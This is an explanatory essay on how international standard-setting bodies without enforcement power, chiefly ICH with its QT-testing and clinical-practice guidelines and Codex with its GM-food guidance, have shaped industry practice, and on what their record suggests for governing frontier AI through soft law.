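# How International Standard-Setting Bodies Without Enforcement Power Have Shaped Frontier Technology, and What This Means for AI Safety

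## Five standard-setting bodies and how voluntary guidance can take effect

International standard-setting bodies publish standards, which are agreed documents on how to design a product, carry out a test or run an organisation. Some bodies call theirs guidelines or recommendations. Five have dealt at length with new technologies or with industries that resisted guidance: the World Health Organization (WHO); the International Telecommunication Union (ITU); the Codex Alimentarius Commission, which sets food standards; the International Organization for Standardization (ISO); and the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), which writes guidelines on how companies test and make medicines. None of them can fine a company or order its product off the market, but companies follow much of what they publish. It is much harder to establish whether those companies would have behaved differently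 without it.

The answer matters for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, because no global treaty sets safety rules for it. In *Given the Absence of Hard Law, the Roles for Soft Law Functions*, Wallach, Reuel and Kaspersen accept that a treaty would be preferable but argue that governments should not wait for one. They think voluntary arrangements can come first and a later treaty can build on them. The five bodies have worked in roughly this way for decades, and their record is the best available test of the idea.

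### Soft law

Soft law means rules or guidance meant to steer behaviour that create no legal obligation by themselves. A government can copy a standard into a statute, which then binds firms, but the standard itself remains soft law. Soft law can also precede binding law. Wallach and colleagues give the example of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which had no legal force when states first adopted it.

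Those three authors use the term more widely, for any mechanism that helps direct AI toward ethically desirable goals, and they count an insurer's conditions of cover as soft law. This wider usage makes it harder to separate guidance from the pressure to follow it, and so to ask where the pressure came from. An insurer's condition has force because the insurer can refuse cover, whereas a WHO guideline has no comparable force until an insurer, a regulator or somebody else with something to withhold adopts it.

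Two of the five bodies also have binding texts. WHO's International Health Regulations require states to report certain outbreaks, and the ITU's Radio Regulations are a treaty on the use of radio frequencies and satellite orbits. These are ordinary international law and raise different questions from texts that a government or firm may lawfully ignore.

### The five bodies

WHO and the ITU are United Nations agencies, and Codex is a joint commission of WHO and the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO). Governments rely so heavily on the output of ISO and ICH that these two belong in the same group, although neither is strictly intergovernmental.

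Member states govern WHO through the World Health Assembly, where their delegates meet every year. The Assembly votes on some texts, such as codes of conduct for governments and industry, and issues them as recommendations. WHO's staff and the outside experts they convene produce far more guidance, without a vote by governments. A state that ignores either kind risks little. The *Constitution of the World Health Organization* allows the Assembly to suspend a member's voting privileges and services for failing to pay its dues or "in other exceptional circumstances". Even if the Assembly stretched that phrase to cover an ignored guideline, the penalty would fall on a state, not a company.

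The ITU has states as members too, but it also admits companies, universities and industry associations, which pay to take part in the technical work. Engineers from firms and governments draft texts in study groups, each with its own field, such as network security. The ITU calls the results Recommendations. Most technical ones go through a written procedure in which members have four weeks to comment, and the text is approved if nobody raises a substantive objection. If a text touches on regulation or policy, governments decide at a meeting, and one opposing delegation can block it. The ITU has no penalty for disregarding a Recommendation.

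ISO is a federation of national standards bodies, one for each country. Some are government departments and others are private associations. They nominate experts, many of them employees of interested companies, to technical committees that write the drafts. A draft becomes an international standard if two-thirds of the committee's participating members vote for it and no more than a quarter of all votes cast are against it. Fontanelli (2011), in *ISO and Codex Standards and International Trade Law*, notes that scholars disagree on whether to call ISO a hybrid body or a private regulator, given its mixed membership and voluntary standards. ISO sells its standards, so a firm has to buy the text before it can follow it. ISO publishes guidelines for the auditors who certify firms but does not certify anyone itself, and it has no means of acting against a firm that ignores its standards.

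Codex has the most formal drafting process of the five. The Codex Alimentarius Commission's *Who we are* lists 188 member countries, the European Union and 246 observer organisations, 171 of them non-governmental. Industry groups far outnumber consumer associations among the non-governmental observers, according to the official reports that Fontanelli cites. A national government or one of the commission's subsidiary bodies usually proposes a new text, and a specialised committee then works on it. Members and observers comment in two rounds. The commission's *About Codex texts* sets out eight steps in all, which can take several years.

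Under the rules of procedure of the Codex Alimentarius Commission, members must make every effort to adopt a standard by consensus and may vote only if that fails. Each country then has one vote, and a simple majority of the votes cast decides. The government that chairs a drafting committee pays its running costs, and delegations generally pay for their own travel, which presumably favours countries with money and specialists to spare. The strongest follow-up the rules provide for is that the heads of FAO and WHO may ask members what action they have taken on a recommendation.

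ICH began in April 1990 as a joint project of drug regulators and research-based drug companies from the United States, the European Union and Japan. It became a non-profit association under Swiss law in October 2015. It had 8 members that year, and 25 members and 43 observers by June 2026, according to Swissmedic's *Meeting of the International Council for Harmonisation* (2026). The members are regulatory authorities and industry associations, so individual companies take part only through their associations.

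ICH describes its procedure as five steps. First, a working group of experts writes and signs off a technical document. Second, all members, including industry, must agree on the document before the regulators alone adopt it as a draft guideline. Third, the regulators put the draft out for public comment in their own countries, and the working group considers the replies. Fourth, the regulators alone adopt the final text, and fifth, they implement it at home. The guideline on stability testing, which concerns how well a medicine keeps its quality over time, illustrates the pace. RAPS's *ICH adopts Q1 guideline on stability testing*, a notice from a professional society for regulatory staff, dates the draft to April 2025 and the final version to 26 November 2026.

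ICH has slightly more hold over its members than the other four bodies have over theirs. *ICH Reform* (Lindström-Gommers, 2016), written by the chair of the ICH Assembly, gives a regulatory member's main duty as an "expectation to implement" the guidelines and an industry member's as active support for compliance. To join, a regulator must already have implemented three of the guidelines, which cover stability testing, the manufacture of active ingredients and the conduct of clinical trials. Implementation also counts when newer members seek election to the committee that runs the association. ICH can therefore withhold membership or a committee seat from a regulator, but it has nothing to withhold from a company, which answers to the regulator in each country where it wants to sell.

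### Four meanings of influence

Calling a standard influential can mean that governments adopted it, that firms adopted it, that firms changed what they do, or that the world improved as a result. The Codex text on HACCP ("hazard analysis and critical control points"), a method for managing food safety, shows how much a standard's influence can differ between these senses. A factory using HACCP identifies where contamination could arise in its process, picks the points where it can control the hazard, sets a limit for each, such as a minimum cooking temperature, and monitors whether the process stays within the limit.

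FoodNavigator's *Codex Alimentarius* (2025) reports that food businesses around the world use HACCP and that many countries have written it into national law. Both are examples of uptake, meaning that countries or companies have written a voluntary text into their rules or policies. Neither establishes a change in practice, meaning a difference in what firms do that would not have occurred without the guidance. To establish that, one would need to know, for example, whether a factory now checks a temperature that it previously did not. If the change in practice then improved outcomes, fewer people would fall ill.

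Each step can fail even if the one before it succeeds. A government may pass a rule but never inspect anyone. A firm may publish a policy or hold a certificate without changing its daily practice, which is known as paper compliance. A firm may also change its practice in good faith without benefiting the public, if the standard addresses the wrong hazard.

The standard-setting bodies know that adoption alone is not enough. The head of FAO, Qu Dongyu, told the Codex session of July 2026 that "Impact depends on implementation". But the bodies tend to measure uptake because it is easier to observe. *ICH survey shows uptick in guideline implementation* (Eglovitch, 2024) reports that a survey commissioned by ICH found that adoption had risen since 2019 among observers and non-founding members, with "good alignment" between companies and regulators on adherence. This is respectable evidence of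 adoption and some evidence of adherence, but it does not show whether medicines became safer.

### Five routes to binding effect

A text that obliges nobody can still leave a firm with little choice. This can come about in five ways.

1. A gatekeeper requires it. A gatekeeper is an actor, such as a drug regulator, a large buyer or an insurer, that can refuse a firm something it needs unless the firm follows the standard. The American drug regulator, the FDA, describes the ICH process as including a commitment by regulators to implement the guidelines, so a company seeking approval for a medicine meets them as its regulator's expectations.
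2. Trade law refers to it. The World Trade Organization's agreement on food safety and on animal and plant health, known as the SPS Agreement, names Codex standards as a reference for national rules, as the Codex Alimentarius Commission's *Are Codex standards mandatory?* explains.
3. Products have to work together. A compatibility standard lets equipment from different makers connect, so each firm gains by following it if others do.
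4. Buyers ask for a certificate. Certification is a written statement by an outside auditor that an organisation or product meets a standard, and a supplier without one may lose the order. Fontanelli cites legal commentary that a seller's declared adherence to ISO 9000, a series on quality management, may even count as a term of the supply contract.
5. Reputation or professional norms favour it. Doctors, engineers or scientists come to treat the text as a mark of competent work, and those who depart from it lose standing with colleagues, journals or the public.

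The routes overlap in practice. A car maker that buys only from certified suppliers is both a gatekeeper and a buyer asking for a certificate.

### Why influence is hard to measure

Standards often record what leading firms already do, because the experts who draft them frequently come from those firms and write down methods they know work. These firms comply fully on the day of publication without changing anything, so counting compliant companies overstates the standard's effect. A high count may also only mean that the rules were undemanding. Any effect should appear among the firms that lagged behind, but these firms are the least likely to have sat on the committee or to answer a survey.

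Careful firms also tend to volunteer first, so simply comparing firms that adopt a standard with those that do not can be misleading. Suppose that certified factories have 2 injuries a year for every hundred workers and uncertified factories have 5. If the rates were 2.5 and 5.5 before any of the certified factories applied, both groups improved by 0.5 over the same period, and certification made no detectable difference. To measure the standard's effect, a researcher needs figures from before it existed, for adopters and for similar firms that stayed out, and companies often have no reason to keep or publish them.

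The same difficulty affects bodies that screen their members. A regulator must implement three ICH guidelines before it can join, so high implementation of those three among members partly reflects the entry requirement. This might still be real influence if regulators adopted the guidelines in order to join, but a survey of current members cannot show which regulators did so and which already had the same rules for their own reasons.

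National law also complicates how much credit Codex deserves. Where a country has made HACCP compulsory, a factory that starts monitoring its cooking temperatures may be obeying the inspector and may never have heard of Codex. Codex's share of the credit depends on what the government would have done without the standard. If it would have written much the same rule anyway, the standard added little beyond convenience. If officials lacked the expertise and adopted the text because it was available, Codex deserves a large share of the credit, even though the law is what required factories to comply. Evidence from countries that never passed such a law, or from the years before a law took effect, helps to separate the standard's effect from the law's.

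ICH's influence is even harder to separate from that of regulators, because the regulators who adopt its guidelines also apply them to companies. They could demand evidence from drug makers before ICH was founded in 1990, and would have continued to do so without it. ICH's effect is therefore the difference between the common guideline and what each regulator would have required on its own.

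## ICH guidelines on how medicines are tested

A company cannot sell a new medicine in the United States, the European Union or Japan until a regulator approves it, and the regulator decides mainly on studies that the company has run and paid for. Most of the roughly 70 ICH guidelines cover how to design those studies, make the product or report the results. The regulators that adopt the guidelines also decide which medicines to approve, so ICH is the clearest case of voluntary guidance taking effect through a gatekeeper.

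### From concept paper to condition of sale

Work on a guideline starts well before the first of ICH's five formal steps. The FDA's *Procedure for Review and Clearance of ICH Guidelines* (2024), an internal manual, describes an annual cycle in which ICH calls for proposals in the autumn, its Management Committee ranks them, and the Assembly of all members chooses new topics in the spring. A small informal group then writes a concept paper, which sets out the problem, the issues a common guideline should settle, and a timetable. Once the Management Committee approves the paper, an expert working group starts drafting, which is Step 1. The three founding regulators must appoint experts to every group and may send two each. Other members can generally send one but don't have to.

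Industry's formal role ends once the working group has revised the draft in light of public comments. *Introduction to the ICH guideline development process* (Lindstrom, Bonelli and Szepessy, 2020) explains that only the regulators' experts sign off the revised text before it is adopted at Step 4.

At Step 5, each regulator adopts the text through its own procedures. The FDA reissues it as FDA guidance. Its editors may fix spelling and formatting, but every ICH party would have to approve any substantive change, so the American text is in effect the ICH text. In the EU, a committee of the European Medicines Agency (EMA) endorses the guideline, and the agency usually publishes it about six months before applying it. In a notice, the Egyptian Drug Authority (2026) formally adopted ICH's guidelines on manufacturing quality and told applicants to plan for them.

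Even then the text is not law. The FDA prints "Contains Nonbinding Recommendations" at the top of each page, and a company may take another approach if it satisfies the underlying statutes. But the company has to persuade the same agency that its alternative is good enough, after it has spent years on the product and while each month of delay costs it sales. Under the FDA's *E14 Clinical Evaluation of QT/QTc Interval Prolongation and Proarrhythmic Potential* (2005), a guideline on drugs that disturb heart rhythm, failure to assess that risk adequately can be "justification to delay or deny marketing authorization". Companies understand this. *An open-label, multicenter, phase Ib study investigating the effect of apalutamide*, a report on a prostate cancer drug, calls the E14 assessment "a regulatory requirement".

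### Good clinical practice and the Common Technical Document

E6, the ICH guideline on good clinical practice, sets out how to run a trial on people so that participants are protected and the data are reliable. It divides duties among the sponsor (usually the company that pays for the trial), the investigators (the doctors who carry it out) and the ethics committee that reviews it. Regulators send inspectors to check compliance. EMA's *Annual Report of the Good Clinical Practice Inspectors Working Group 2024* (2024) reports 67 inspections that year.

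The latest revision, E6(R3), took more than five years. The Assembly chose the topic in June 2019, and the main text and its first annex came into effect in the EU on 23 July 2025, according to EMA's *ICH E6(R3) Good Clinical Practice*. Its central idea is "quality by design". Before a trial starts, the sponsor identifies the factors that matter most for participants' safety and the reliability of the results, then concentrates its checks on those. In a trial of a blood pressure drug, for instance, checking the calibration of the monitors matters more than checking the spelling of street names in patients' files, because a badly calibrated monitor could ruin the result. The revision also adds much more guidance on data governance, which covers how sponsors collect, protect and track trial data.

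Before the revision, ICH had already set out the idea in another guideline, E8(R1), as Karen Harvey, a director at the trial services company WCG, points out in its *Unlocking Success ICH E6R3 BPD Playbook* (2026). But by 2024, E8(R1) was among the guidelines that newer ICH regulators had implemented least, while nearly all of them applied E6. Including the idea in E6 may therefore affect more trials than including it in E8(R1) did. It is hard to tell so soon whether sponsors now run trials differently. WCG's *The 2025 Avoca State of the Industry Report* (2025) surveyed companies on their steps towards adoption, but WCG sells help with compliance, and a step can be as little as a training course.

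The Common Technical Document, or M4, is a shared format for drug applications. It has five modules. The first holds administrative papers that differ by region. The other four hold summaries, data on manufacturing quality, results of laboratory and animal studies, and clinical trial reports. A company can therefore prepare most of an application once and send it to many regulators, and reviewers know where to find each item. The FDA notes that regulators in all ICH regions accept the electronic version.

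M4 works partly as a compatibility standard, and its effect is unusually easy to establish. Companies would have tested their drugs and applied for approval without it, but they are very unlikely to have all chosen the same order of modules by chance. However, M4 changed the paperwork and doesn't set a level of safety that a medicine has to reach.

### E14 and the thorough QT study

E14 is a better test of whether a guideline can make reluctant firms do something expensive. It concerns the QT interval, the time the heart muscle takes to discharge and recharge electrically with each beat, as measured on an electrocardiogram (ECG). The interval is usually around 400 milliseconds (ms). Some drugs lengthen it, which can trigger torsade de pointes, a rapid and sometimes fatal abnormal heartbeat.

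Doctors noticed the problem in the 1950s in patients taking the heart drug quinidine, according to the FDA's *Finding a Better Test for Predicting the Risk Drugs Pose*. It later appeared with antihistamines, antidepressants and painkillers, and several drugs left the market in the 1990s and early 2000s. European regulators issued the first guidance on testing for it in December 1997. *Cardiac Repolarisation and Drug Regulation* (2007) reports that the guidance caused "acrimony in the industry", although companies were testing routinely ten years later. ICH adopted E14 in May 2005.

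#### How the study works

E14 introduced the "thorough QT study", a separate trial, usually in healthy volunteers, who receive the new drug, a placebo, or a drug known to lengthen the QT interval slightly. Researchers often give the new drug at well above the normal dose, to cover patients who end up with unusually large amounts of it in their blood, for example because their kidneys work poorly. *No Evidence of QTc Interval Prolongation With Baxdrostat Treatment* reports tests of a blood pressure drug at up to 32 mg, when the highest dose under study for patients was 2 mg. Researchers use the known QT-prolonging drug, commonly the antibiotic moxifloxacin, to check that the study can detect a small effect. If they cannot detect its effect of about 5 ms, they cannot claim that the new drug has none.

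The QT interval shortens when the heart beats faster, so researchers correct it for heart rate (QTc). One common formula, Fridericia's, is QTc = QT / RR^(1/3), where RR is the time between beats in seconds. Bazett's formula uses the square root instead of the cube root. For a QT of 380 ms at 75 beats a minute (RR = 0.8), Fridericia's formula gives 409 ms and Bazett's gives 425 ms. The 16 ms gap is larger than the effect researchers are looking for in the study, but it mostly cancels out when they compare the drug with a placebo, unless the drug also changes the heart rate. ICH originally requested both figures in E14 and stopped routinely requesting Bazett's in 2012.

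At each time point after dosing, the researchers subtract the average change in QTc on placebo from the average change on the drug. They take the largest of these differences and calculate the upper end of its one-sided 95% confidence interval, which is roughly the largest true effect consistent with the data. The study is negative, meaning it raises no concern, if this upper bound is below 10 ms.

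The 10 ms limit therefore applies to the upper bound, not to the estimate. Suppose the estimated effect is 4 ms, with a standard error (a measure of its imprecision) of 2 ms. The upper bound is 4 + 1.645 × 2 = 7.3 ms, and the drug passes. If the estimate is 7 ms with the same standard error, the bound is 10.3 ms, which is over the limit, and the study is positive even though the estimate is well under 10 ms. With about four times as many volunteers, the standard error would fall to 1 ms and the bound to 8.6 ms, so the same drug would pass. A company with a harmless drug therefore has good reason to pay for a large study. The painkiller oliceridine was within the limit at the normal dose, where it lengthened the interval by 7 ms with an upper bound of 9 ms, but exceeded it at double the dose, where the effect was 12 ms and the bound 14 ms.

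ICH set the bound at 10 ms to give reasonable assurance that a drug's true average effect is no more than about 5 ms, because drugs with effects that small do not appear to cause torsade. The evidence was inconclusive for effects between 5 and 20 ms. FDA slides describe the threshold as very sensitive, since it is an increase of about 2%. After a positive result, which does not show that a drug is dangerous, the company normally has to take more ECGs in its later trials.

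#### Cost and effect on practice

E14 clearly changed what companies did. They had run about 450 thorough QT studies by the FDA's count, at a total cost of more than $1 billion. *An Alternative Path to TQT Studies* (Applied Clinical Trials, 2016) gives a price of $2 million to $4 million per study, which is consistent with that total. It is hard to see why, without E14, a company would have given large doses to healthy people in a separate trial with both a placebo and a known QT-prolonging drug.

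It is less clear how much of this ICH caused. European regulators had acted on their own eight years earlier, so companies would probably have run some kind of QT test anyway. ICH added a single study design and threshold that regulators in all three founding regions accepted, so companies did not have to meet different demands in each.

The guideline's effect on patients is also hard to isolate. Ji, Johannesen and Garnett (2025), in *FDA's insights*, report that no drug has left the US market because of torsade since the FDA began applying it. All three work at the FDA, but withdrawals are public, so the claim is easy to check. This record is encouraging after the withdrawals of the previous decade. But while the guideline has been in use, chemists have also become better at avoiding molecules that block hERG, a channel in heart cells whose blockage is the most common cause of a long QT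 interval. E14 and a companion guideline on laboratory and animal tests gave them a reason to do so, but advancing knowledge would have helped them anyway.

#### The drugs that companies gave up

Critics argue that the test also stopped harmless drugs. Many drugs lengthen the QT interval without causing torsade. For example, a drug that blocks hERG may also act on sodium and calcium channels in a way that steadies the heart. The FDA itself acknowledges that "some safe drugs are probably still being considered risky".

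Regulators rejected few drugs on this ground once companies applied for approval. Of 205 applications that Applied Clinical Trials cites, 46 involved drugs that lengthened the QT interval, and the FDA approved 41 of these with warnings or restrictions on the label. The losses would have come earlier, when companies dropped candidates at the first hint of a QT effect. Alex Zapesochny, then head of the ECG company iCardiac, said that large drug makers had told his firm they sometimes did this. His firm stood to gain from a new testing method, but Ji and colleagues mention that scientists also worried about this practice.

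Nobody has a good count of the abandoned drugs. Applied Clinical Trials estimates that about 60% of new molecular entities are discontinued, but it does not make clear which drugs the total includes, and the total can hardly be every drug in development. Companies seldom publish why they drop a drug, and nobody can know which dropped drugs were safe without a full trial.

In *The cost-effectiveness of drug regulation*, Bouvy, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2012) modelled a typical QT-prolonging antipsychotic entering the American and European markets with and without E14. None of their results favoured the regulation, even when they varied several assumptions. The largest cost was ECG monitoring of patients who took the drug, not the thorough QT study. The result depends on the choice of drug, since a model of one antipsychotic leaves out any benefit from E14 steering chemists away from worse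 molecules. Still, it suggests that the public can get poor value from a guideline even when firms follow it faithfully.

#### The cheaper method

ICH has amended E14 through a series of questions and answers, which the FDA's *E14 and S7B Clinical and Nonclinical Evaluation of QT/QTc Interval Prolongation* (2026) traces from June 2008 to August 2026. The most important amendment, in December 2015, let companies replace a separate study with ECGs from the early trials they already run to find a safe dose.

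Those trials are small, so comparing drug and placebo at each time point would give very wide confidence intervals. Instead, the researchers pool the data from all doses and times and model how QTc changes with the concentration of the drug in the blood. They use the model to predict the effect at the highest concentration likely to occur in patients. The upper confidence bound on that effect still has to be below 10 ms. The trial doesn't need the known QT-prolonging drug if it reaches about twice that concentration, because any real effect should then be large enough to see.

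Before ICH accepted this, the FDA and its partners, working with a consortium that included drug companies, tested the method on drugs that had already been through thorough QT studies, and the results agreed. Applied Clinical Trials estimated that sponsors could save more than 80% of the cost.

Companies responded quickly. Ji and colleagues examined all 424 QT reports under E14 that the FDA reviewed between January 2016 and July 2024. Thorough QT studies fell from 75% of the reports in 2016 to 47% in 2017 and 41% in 2023, while the share using the new substitute rose from 6% to 39%. The number of thorough QT studies stayed fairly stable because total submissions grew, but the studies became smaller. Those that used concentration modelling as the main analysis had median samples 35% to 67% smaller, depending on the design.

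In the same data, sponsors had asked to use the substitute in 38 of the 134 thorough QT studies conducted in 2016 or later. The FDA had refused 36 of these requests, most often because the drug had not reached high enough concentrations. Although the guideline is formally voluntary, the refused companies then paid for multimillion-dollar trials they had tried to avoid. These figures are a poor guide to how often the FDA refuses in general, because a company that gets permission usually runs no thorough QT study and so isn't counted. Figures in *A Conceptual Translational Bench-to-Bedside Cardiac Safety Framework* show that European regulators endorsed most such requests.

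Since 2022, good laboratory and animal results have been able to make up for a lower drug concentration in the human study. For nirmatrelvir, the antiviral in the Covid-19 medicine Paxlovid, Pfizer's study had only 10 healthy volunteers and reached 1.5 times the highest expected concentration. Tests on the hERG channel and in monkeys showed little risk, and the FDA accepted the combined results in place of a thorough QT study.

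ICH took ten years to accept the cheaper method. One reason, given in an answer ICH adopted in 2012, is that its process suits setting policy "once the science in a particular area has become more or less clear" and is generally a poor way to validate new technology. With E14, regulators first set a cautious test, then relaxed it as data from the studies came in. In 2006 the FDA set up a specialist team to review the studies, and the team soon saw the value of concentration modelling. The 450 expensive studies provided much of the evidence for the cheaper method.

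### What the implementation surveys measured

ICH has commissioned three surveys of how far regulators apply its guidelines. The Centre for Innovation in Regulatory Science, a British subsidiary of the data company Clarivate, carried out the second and third, in 2021 and 2024. *ICH Survey Shows Wide Adoption of Guidelines Among Regulators, Industry* (Brennan, 2019) covers the first survey, *ICH survey shows strong level of guideline implementation* (Eglovitch, 2021) covers the second, and *Report of 2024 Implementation Survey* (GMP Publishing) covers the third.

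| Survey | Regulators covered | Companies responding | Uptake of five mid-tier guidelines |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 15 | 32 | 47% |
| 2021 | 10 | 30 | 64% |
| 2024 | 19 | 26 | 73% |

ICH sorts its guidelines into three tiers by importance. The five in the table form Tier 2 and apply to regulators outside the founding group. Three cover reporting side effects, one is a standard medical vocabulary, and the fifth is the Common Technical Document. Most of the recent rise came from the vocabulary and a format for sending individual case reports electronically. Implementation of Tier 3 guidelines rose from 70% in 2021 to 79% in 2024.

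The trend is probably real, but the percentages are less exact than they look. The surveys did not cover the same regulators each time. The 2024 figures are also hard to reconcile. Nine of the ten newer members had implemented at least 80% of the Tier 2 guidelines and the lowest score was 40%, which puts their average above 73%, so the headline figure must cover a different group or use a different count. Regulators also had an incentive to score well, because ICH used the results to decide who could stand for its Management Committee.

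The surveys were designed to measure what regulators do. In each round, regulators described their own implementation and companies gave their view of the same regulators. The two accounts generally agreed, so the regulators are less likely to have grossly exaggerated. But nobody asked the companies to prove that they had changed their own trials or factories. The 2021 sample included only companies that develop new drugs, so it left out makers of cheap generic drugs, who might find the guidelines more of a burden. In 2024, 30% of the companies approached did not reply.

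In the 2024 survey, the five founding and long-standing regulators had implemented 86% to 100% of a selection of Tier 3 guidelines but adhered to only 28% to 86%. Implementing a guideline means bringing it into the regulator's rules, and adhering to it means applying it properly in daily work. The weakest results were for four guidelines that ICH completed in 2022, on subjects such as continuous manufacturing and the collection of safety data late in a drug's development. The low scores may reflect a shortage of cases more than resistance, although the survey cannot rule out resistance. A regulator can publish a guideline quickly, but it cannot show that it applies the guideline until companies submit relevant products. Brennan's account of the 2019 round supports this reading, since regulators and companies sometimes found it "too early to assess based on limited experience".

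A survey of industry staff was less encouraging. In 2024 ISPE, a professional society for pharmaceutical engineers, emailed more than 8,000 people about two guidelines on laboratory methods for testing medicines, one of which, Q14, was new. ISPE reported that only a small fraction of respondents were ready to implement Q14. Respondents named cost, inexperience, a lack of acceptance by regulators worldwide and a lack of value as the main barriers. They were not a random sample, but ISPE asked them about readiness inside companies, which ICH's surveys largely did not cover.

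### Q12 and changes after approval

Q12 has run into more difficulty than E14. It covers changes a company makes to its manufacturing after a medicine is on the market, such as installing new equipment or switching suppliers. A company that sells in many countries may need permission from each regulator before using an improved process everywhere, and their decisions can come years apart. Under Q12, the company and the regulator agree in advance which features of the process are so critical that changing them requires prior approval. The company manages changes to the other features under its own quality system.

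Four regulators said in 2021 that they were still implementing Q12, Eglovitch reported. In 2024 it was again among the guidelines that the newer members had implemented least. In the 2021 survey, regulators gave several reasons for slow uptake of other guidelines, including a lack of staff or expertise and conflict with local rules. Both seem likely to apply more strongly to Q12, because it affects a regulator's procedures for handling changes, which in many countries are fixed in law. A regulator also needs inspectors to check that it can trust a company's quality system before it gives up prior review.

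The incentives also differ from those under E14. A company that ignores E14 risks losing its approval, so it complies even if the study is expensive, whereas a company that ignores Q12 keeps asking for permission as before. The benefit of using Q12 depends on how many regulators take part, since one country that insists on full review can delay a change in a factory that supplies them all. Q12 therefore requires regulators to change, and ICH has little leverage over them. Q12 is not one of the three guidelines that a regulator must implement to join ICH.

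### Industry's part in writing the rules

An obvious objection to ICH is that drug companies help write the rules regulators judge them by. Industry associations are founding members, and their experts take part from the first draft. An early RAPS article, written when ICH covered three main markets, called it "something of an opaque organization" because it released no minutes, transcripts or webcasts of its meetings. ICH has since started publishing work plans and expanded well beyond those markets, but patients' groups still have no vote.

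The 2015 change to E14 shows why people worry. Companies wanted a cheaper test, and a consortium that included them helped produce the evidence for one. iCardiac analysed the data, its chief scientific officer wrote many of the resulting papers, and the new rule created demand for the kind of ECG analysis iCardiac sold.

The reply is that industry can argue for a text but cannot adopt one, and that only regulators decide whether an application meets the guideline. The record on E14 supports this fairly well. Industry took part in ICH throughout, and still ended up with a test that cost it more than $1 billion. When the cheaper method arrived, the FDA refused it to companies whose data fell short. There is also a practical reason to include companies. They hold most of the data on how drugs behave in trials and factories, and a guideline that ignored those data might be impossible to follow.

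This reply is weaker for the earlier stages of the process. Working groups decide by consensus, so an industry association can slow or soften a draft before the public sees it, and outsiders would struggle to detect this. For E6(R3), EMA tried to involve more people by holding a workshop for patients and health professionals in June 2020, before the drafting was far along. The stronger safeguard is probably that regulators can act without ICH if they have to. European regulators issued their 1997 guidance despite the industry's anger, and eight years later the industry's associations agreed to a common version of the test.

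## Codex guidelines on genetically modified and cell-cultured food

Unlike the regulators in ICH, Codex members are not expected to implement the texts they adopt. Since 1995, however, a government that blocks imports under rules stricter than Codex's may have to defend those rules at the World Trade Organization (WTO). Genetically modified (GM) crops were the first major food technology on which Codex wrote guidance under these conditions. Meat grown from animal cells came next, but members have not yet agreed to start writing guidance on it.

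### What a developer must show

Codex adopted its guideline on food from GM plants in 2003. The drafters had a practical problem because toxicologists cannot test a whole food the way they test a chemical. For a pesticide, they feed animals doses far above what people would consume, find the highest dose that does no harm, and divide it by a safety factor. But a rat cannot eat a thousand times a person's share of maize, and feeding it almost nothing but maize could make it ill for reasons unrelated to the modification. Many ordinary foods would also do badly in such tests, because they naturally contain harmful substances.

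Codex Alimentarius' *Guideline for the Conduct of Food Safety Assessment of Foods* (2003) recommends comparing a new food with its "conventional counterpart", a related variety that people have long eaten safely. The developer looks for differences and then assesses whether each one is safe. Codex calls the starting point of this comparison "substantial equivalence". The assessment ends with a judgement on whether the new food is as safe as its counterpart, which is a weaker claim than saying it is safe in every respect.

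The developer first describes the crop, the organism that supplied the new gene, and every piece of DNA that could have entered the plant. It then determines how many copies of the DNA entered the plant's genome, where they are, and whether they disrupted an existing gene or could produce an unplanned protein. It must also show that the new trait is stable over several generations.

The developer next assesses the new substances that the plant makes, which are usually proteins. It compares each protein's amino acid sequence with those of known toxins and checks whether heat and digestive fluids break the protein down. If people have never safely eaten anything similar, the developer may also have to feed the protein to animals. Every new protein in the food also needs an allergy assessment, which combines several tests because no single one predicts allergies reliably. Under an annex to the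 guideline, assessors treat a cross-reaction with a known allergen as possible if the two proteins are more than 35% identical over a stretch of at least 80 amino acids.

The developer also grows the modified crop alongside its unmodified parent and measures the main nutrients and natural toxins in both. A statistically significant difference is not enough to cause concern. For example, if the modified maize has 8% less of a vitamin than its parent, but the amount varies by 40% among maize varieties already on sale, an assessor would probably treat the difference as normal variation.

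The guideline does not cover animal feed or environmental risks, such as the spread of a new gene to wild plants. These are large omissions, since farmers feed much of the world's GM maize and soya to livestock and many objections to GM crops concern the environment. The method also requires a conventional counterpart for comparison, so it would help little with a plant unlike anything people already eat.

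### From guideline to approval rules

Several regulators built the Codex method into their own procedures. Japan's Food Safety Commission included it in its 2004 assessment standards, and the Indian Council of Medical Research based its 2008 guidelines on the Codex text. The joint food regulator of Australia and New Zealand also assesses GM foods in line with Codex. The European Union uses the same basic comparison, but since 2013 it has also required a 90-day rodent feeding study for each new single modification. Under the Codex guideline, regulators request animal studies on the whole food only if the other data are insufficient.

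Developers run the tests required by the most demanding of their main markets. Traders mix grain from many farms, so a variety that one large importer has not approved can hold up a whole shipment. A developer therefore usually seeks approval in the main importing countries before it sells the seed widely. Its application includes the DNA analysis, field trials of composition, allergen searches and digestion tests that Codex recommends, plus the rodent study if it wants to sell in Europe.

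Codex deserves only part of the credit for this testing. The FDA published its policy on foods from new plant varieties in 1992, and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, a group of mostly rich countries, set out substantial equivalence in 1993. Firms also ran some of the tests before Codex recommended them. In the mid-1990s, the seed company Pioneer Hi-Bred had a soybean containing a Brazil nut protein tested against blood serum from people with nut allergies. The serum reacted, and the company dropped the product.

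Codex probably mattered more in countries that wrote detailed food safety procedures after 2003. Their officials could adopt a method that most governments had already accepted instead of choosing between the American and European systems. Without Codex, they might have copied one of those systems, and developers would then have run many of the same tests.

### How trade law changed the weight of Codex texts

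The SPS Agreement came into force with the WTO in 1995. Its central duty is that governments "shall base" their food safety measures on international standards, meaning those of Codex, where these exist (quoted in Klotz, 2018, *The Nexus between the World Trade Organization and Codex Alimentarius*).

If a government's measure conforms to a Codex standard, WTO tribunals presume that it is necessary to protect health and consistent with the agreement. A government may choose a higher level of protection than Codex offers if it has a scientific justification, which in practice means a risk assessment that supports the measure. If the evidence is insufficient, the government may act provisionally while it looks for more.

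Suppose the Codex limit for a pesticide residue is 10 micrograms per kilogram. An importing country that adopts this limit has a strong defence against any complaint. If it sets a limit of 5 and rejects a shipment, the exporter's government can bring a challenge, and the importing country must have an assessment that supports the lower limit. A country with a limit of 20, or no limit, faces little risk of a challenge because it is not keeping anyone's goods out. The agreement therefore puts pressure on governments that are stricter than Codex and hardly any on those that are laxer. It also binds only governments, so a company with a grievance has to persuade its own government to bring the case.

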